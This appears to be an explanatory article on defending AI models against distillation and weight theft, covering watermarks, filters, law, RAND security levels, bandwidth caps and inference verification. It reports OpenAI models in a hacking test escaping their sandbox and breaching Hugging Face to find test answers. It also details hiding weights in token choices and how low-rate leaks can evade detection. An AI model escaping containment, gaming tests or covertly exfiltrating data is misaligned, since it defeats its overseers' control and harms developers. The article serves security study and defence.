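Watermarks can help a provider prove copying after it has happened. One common method uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" halves that change with the preceding text. The server makes green tokens slightly more likely. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens, which make up about half of normal text and more of watermarked text.

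A student trained on watermarked answers picks up a weaker form of the same preference. Suppose it writes 10,000 tokens and 5,200 are green. Without a watermark, the expected number is 5,000, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10{,}000}/2 = 50$. The extra 200 green tokens are four standard deviations, and an excess that large would occur by chance about once in 30,000 tests. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander, Fernandez and colleagues detected the effect when only 5% of the training text was watermarked, with a chance of a false alarm below 1 in 100,000. They had access to the student's weights, which a provider would also have if the copier published its model.

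A copier can weaken the mark by having another model rephrase the answers before training. Even clear detection of the mark shows only that the student model learned from the provider's text. Its developer might have bought the text, found it in a public dataset or got it from the web, so the provider would still need account records to show who collected it.

### What Anthropic's new defences achieved

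Anthropic claimed on 12 October that extracted reasoning had fallen by a factor of 10 to 100, or about 90% to 99%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Anthropic had also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after a campaign began. On some days the remaining extraction was too small for Anthropic to measure.

The figure doesn't measure how many ordinary answers copiers still collect, and those can be almost as valuable if the copier then uses reinforcement learning. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* notes that nobody has audited the figure and that attackers may have gone elsewhere. The Information's sources said that tighter rules at Anthropic had pushed Chinese developers towards OpenAI, whose defences they considered looser. Total copying may therefore have fallen by much less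 than 90%.

Even a 99% reduction in the number of exchanges might leave enough to train on. A reduction that large would have left 1.5 million exchanges in Alibaba's alleged campaign, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek used for its student models.

Anthropic acknowledges that it has not yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around the new defences, and that it doesn't know how long they will hold up against new techniques. It expects to have to keep updating them indefinitely as copiers adapt, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*.

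Filters against copying also affect honest customers. Anthropic says its filters wrongly block less than 0.1% of legitimate requests, so a company that sends a million requests a day could lose up to 1,000 of them. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests to make repeated attempts expensive, so honest customers may pay for requests blocked by mistake. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic also gave up significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic. A provider that needed the money more might be less strict.

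### Copying that looks like ordinary use

Providers detect copying best when copiers write their own prompts. Someone who collects other people's conversations with a model is much harder to spot, because the questions come from real users and cover everything they ask about.

A reseller that runs a proxy service passes each customer's question to the provider and the answer back to the customer, so it can easily read and store both. It could also sell these conversations to an AI developer. The developer wouldn't need an account with the provider, and its purchases wouldn't appear in any provider's count of fraudulent requests. The provider might still ban the reseller, but it wouldn't learn who had bought the conversations. Moonshot and DeepSeek could obtain similar data by forwarding their own customers' questions to Claude.

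Bought logs are less useful than a planned campaign in some ways, because the buyer can't choose the questions and the logs don't contain readable hidden reasoning. They may also contain private information. Exame reports that the exchanges Anthropic examined included sensitive details about individual users and large multinational companies.

Providers can tighten their rules for resellers, though they can't always enforce them. In September 2025 Anthropic barred majority-Chinese-owned companies from using Claude anywhere in the world, at an expected cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI*, it had not yet explained how the rule would apply to cloud companies that resell its models. The American agencies warn that some of these intermediaries automatically hide information about the user. The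 agencies want AI developers, cloud companies and resellers to compare their records, since each sees only part of a campaign.

### What the law allows

Trade-secret law gives providers little protection against people who study a model's answers. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, reverse engineering is not an improper way to discover a secret. The EU's 2016 directive lets people observe, study, disassemble and test a product that is publicly available or lawfully in their possession, though a contract can restrict this if the product is not publicly available. Providers therefore rely on their terms of service. OpenAI's terms, for example, generally forbid customers to use its outputs to develop competing models. But it is difficult to sue a foreign company that used false names.

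In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), an American appeals court allowed a trade-secret claim over the mass collection of insurance quotes that anyone could request individually. Sokhansanj doubts that the ruling extends to distillation, because the quotes came from a private database and the case also involved copied code. He wrote in July 2026 that the argument would be different if copiers obtained a model's full hidden reasoning, but that there was no evidence that they had. Anthropic has since accused Moonshot of obtaining it, which could strengthen a provider's case if proved. In one recent lawsuit, the plaintiff claimed that tricking a model into revealing information was trade-secret theft, but the parties settled before the court ruled on the claim.

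Hacking law may suit providers better. Sokhansanj thinks that using false accounts to get back in after a ban could violate the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, although breaking a website's terms has generally not been enough to do so since a Supreme Court decision in 2021.

In April 2026, a House committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would authorise sanctions. In June, Osmonbekov noted in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (2026) that existing export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the government would consider sanctions and export restrictions against Chinese companies whose secret campaigns amounted to intellectual-property theft.

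## Can the weights be taken from the servers instead?

An interface controls what customers receive, but it doesn't protect the servers that hold the weights. Someone who copies the weights from those servers has the exact model and doesn't need to collect answers or train a student model. As with a distilled copy, the provider's account bans and classifiers no longer apply. RAND, an American research organisation, notes in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that a thief then needs only the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and the computing power to run it.

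Developers can't keep the weights entirely offline while serving the model, because the chips that process requests have to read them. Every group of chips that runs the model holds a copy in memory, often in a data centre that belongs to a cloud company. There are more copies in storage and backups, and the researchers who test and retrain the model have copies too. A model with a trillion 8-bit weights takes up one terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. RAND warns that a thief needs only one badly guarded copy, however well the developer protects the others.

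### How weights have leaked so far

The two best-known leaks began with people who had permission to hold the files. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA models to researchers whose applications it had approved, and someone soon posted them online for anyone to download. In January 2024 a model called Miqu appeared online, and the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that it was a Mistral model leaked from a customer with early access. We can't learn much from either case about how well servers protect weights, because the files had already left the developer's control, but both show that a developer can't undo a leak once the files are public.

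No developer of a leading closed model seems to have confirmed a theft of its weights in 2025 or 2026. This is some evidence against theft by ordinary criminals, who would probably try to sell or publish the files. It is much weaker evidence against theft by governments, which could use a stolen model quietly. RAND reports that most long-running intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-funded state attacks they knew of had never become public.

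A break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how quickly the threat is changing. According to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*, the intruders were OpenAI models that the company was testing for hacking ability, with some of their refusals reduced. The test environment was isolated except for a program that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that program and used it to reach the internet. They then used stolen credentials and other flaws to run code on Hugging Face's servers, where they were looking for answers to the test.

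The breach exposed internal datasets and credentials, and ITPro doesn't mention any stolen weights. But the models also exploited flaws in OpenAI's research environment on their way out, and developers keep copies of their weights in environments like that. Anyone with a capable enough model may soon be able to carry out attacks that once required a skilled team.

### Whom a developer has to keep out

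RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories. Attackers can exploit a software flaw to run their own code, log in with stolen passwords, break the system that checks who may log in, or bypass it, for example through a forgotten backup. They can tap cables or pick up signals from the hardware. They can enter the building, tamper with a supplier's products, or bribe or blackmail employees. The remaining category covers attacks specific to AI, including distillation and extraction by queries.

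Many of these attacks are cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a computer. The breach of LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. A fix had been available for more than two years.

RAND then describes five security levels, each including everything in the levels below it. It based the levels on the literature and on interviews with more than 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government.

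| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, records of who used the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard |
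| SL4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence agencies and state-backed groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, trusted execution environments |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage with no network connection, except for weights in production use |

From SL3 upwards, the developer's own staff also work through an interface. An engineer sends an experiment to a system that holds the weights and gets back the results. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should still have direct access. Some thought the weights couldn't be secure unless at most a few dozen people had it, while others considered this limit unnecessary or unrealistic.

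They disagreed even more about the top two levels. Some believed that SL3 would stop any attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a major state. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

Developers say fairly little about the level they have reached. Anthropic gave one of the fuller accounts in 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-3. It described more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must approve any access to the weights and a restriction that lets employees' computers run only approved programs. The policy behind ASL-3 required the company to check that it was "highly protected against non-state attackers" trying to steal the weights. That is roughly SL3 in RAND's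 terms, although Anthropic said it still had to improve its defences against more sophisticated insiders.

Anthropic was describing its own security, and it didn't claim to be able to stop a state. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) gives a vague outside view. It says the measures in its lower levels resemble good industry practice, which most leading developers "might already be implementing".

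That report deals with design know-how, such as a better training method, which is harder to protect than weights. Someone can pass on a useful idea in a short conversation or pick it up from a colleague's screen. Stealing the weights means transferring a terabyte of data, and developers can use that size to help protect them.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

A developer can cap the rate at which data leaves the network that holds the weights. If the cap is 10 megabits per second, copying one terabyte takes

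$$\frac{8\times 10^{12}\ \text{bits}}{10^{7}\ \text{bits per second}} = 800{,}000\ \text{seconds} \approx 9.3\ \text{days}$$

At 10 gigabits per second, an ordinary speed in a data centre, copying the weights would take 13 minutes. A transfer lasting nine days would give a security team a reasonable chance to notice the unusual traffic and cut it off. The thief could halve the time by first rounding the weights to 4 bits, which usually does little harm to the model.

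Customers would hardly notice the cap, because text needs little bandwidth. An answer that arrives at 100 tokens a second, with about four bytes per token, uses 3,200 bits per second, so a 10-megabit connection can serve about 3,000 people at once. But a provider with millions of users needs many such connections. A thief who controls a hundred of them can take the terabyte in a little over two hours, so the cap has to apply to all the connections together.

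Anthropic introduced limits of this kind with ASL-3 and called them preliminary. It didn't say in its announcement how low they are. It expects eventually to lower them until even a thief who had broken into much of its network would find it very difficult to get the weights out before being noticed. Anthropic also says that setting the limits forced it to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which helped it detect other problems.

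RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure in 2024. Some called it extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, while others thought it ineffective and very disruptive. The calculation supports the first group for text, but a low cap would presumably be much more disruptive for researchers who move large files between data centres all day.

### Smuggling weights out inside the answers

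A cap on outgoing traffic can't be lower than the traffic customers pay for. A thief who has taken over the servers could therefore hide the weights in the model's answers and have an accomplice collect them by posing as a customer. Suppose the model gives "Paris" a 67% chance of being the next token and "Lyon" 24%. The thief could make the server output "Paris" to send a 0 and "Lyon" to send a 1. Each answer would still read naturally, and the accomplice could turn the choices back into the weights.

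*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to detect this. Software calculates a server's seemingly random choices from a starting number called a seed. If the seed produces 0.30, and "Paris" covers the range from 0 to 0.67, a server working as intended has to choose "Paris". The provider records the seed with every answer. A separate, trusted server then repeats the calculation for a random sample of answers and checks whether each token matches.

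Checking an answer takes much less server time than generating it, because the second server already has the complete answer and can process all the tokens in one pass instead of generating them one by one.

Honest servers sometimes fail the check because chips add long lists of numbers in varying orders, which changes the rounding slightly. If the seed produces 0.66999, a tiny difference in the probabilities decides between "Paris" and "Lyon", and an honest server could output either. In the experiments by Rinberg and colleagues, about 2% of tokens were close calls like this. A thief who wants to stay hidden can hide data only in these tokens. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, that allows 20 choices between two options, which carry 20 bits, compared with about 17,600 bits if the thief could choose freely from a vocabulary of 200,000 at every position.

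For a Qwen model with 30 billion weights, the check limited the hidden data to less than 0.5% of what the answers could otherwise carry. If a provider sends out a terabyte of text a day, that limit raises the time needed to steal a one-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days. By then the developer may well have replaced the model.

The one-day starting point makes the defence look more effective, because it assumes a thief could fill every answer with only weights. A thief who already had to write natural text would be slower even without the check, so the check would slow them down by a smaller factor. On the other hand, 0.5% is an upper limit, and Rinberg and colleagues expect real thieves to achieve much less.

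False alarms are a more practical problem. The paper's abstract gives a rate below 1%, but the main text gives 0.01%. If the rate applies to single tokens, a legitimate answer of 500 tokens would set off about five alarms at 1%, while about one in 20 such answers would set off an alarm at 0.01%. Either rate would overwhelm a security team that investigated every alarm.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested this by raising an alarm at the first token that the 2025 method classed as dangerous. The alarm went off in at least 98% of honest series of 250 answers, while a thief who didn't know the seed escaped every time. Their own test adds up weak evidence over many answers. It detected that thief after 6 to 14 answers, depending on the model, and never flagged an honest server.

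A thief who knew the seed and hid data only in the closest choices between tokens did better. On one model, the new test did not detect a leak of 0.03 bits per token within 250 answers. At that rate, stealing a terabyte of weights would take almost three years if the servers sent out a terabyte of text a day. But a 128-bit encryption key would fit into about 4,200 tokens, or a handful of long answers, and an accomplice who already had an encrypted backup of the weights would need only the key.

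### Reading weights from a chip's radiation

The method by Rinberg and colleagues assumes that data can leave only through the answers, but working chips also give off electromagnetic radiation that depends on the numbers they process. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) used this radiation to recover weights from two small Nvidia boards of the kind built into cameras and drones. As in the attacks on white-box ciphers, the attacker tests guesses against many measurements. The attacker had to open the device, place a probe at the chip, and know the model's architecture and inputs. Measuring took one to ten days, and calculating each weight then took five or six minutes. At that speed, one computer would need more than nine million years to calculate a trillion weights, although many computers could share the work. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) found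 faster methods and extended the attack to tensor cores, the parts of a GPU that do most of the calculations in language models. It also picked up signals, from a metre away and through glass, from a consumer graphics card running a language model, but describes that part as exploratory. It points out that a thief needs far fewer weights if the company changed only a small part of a published model.
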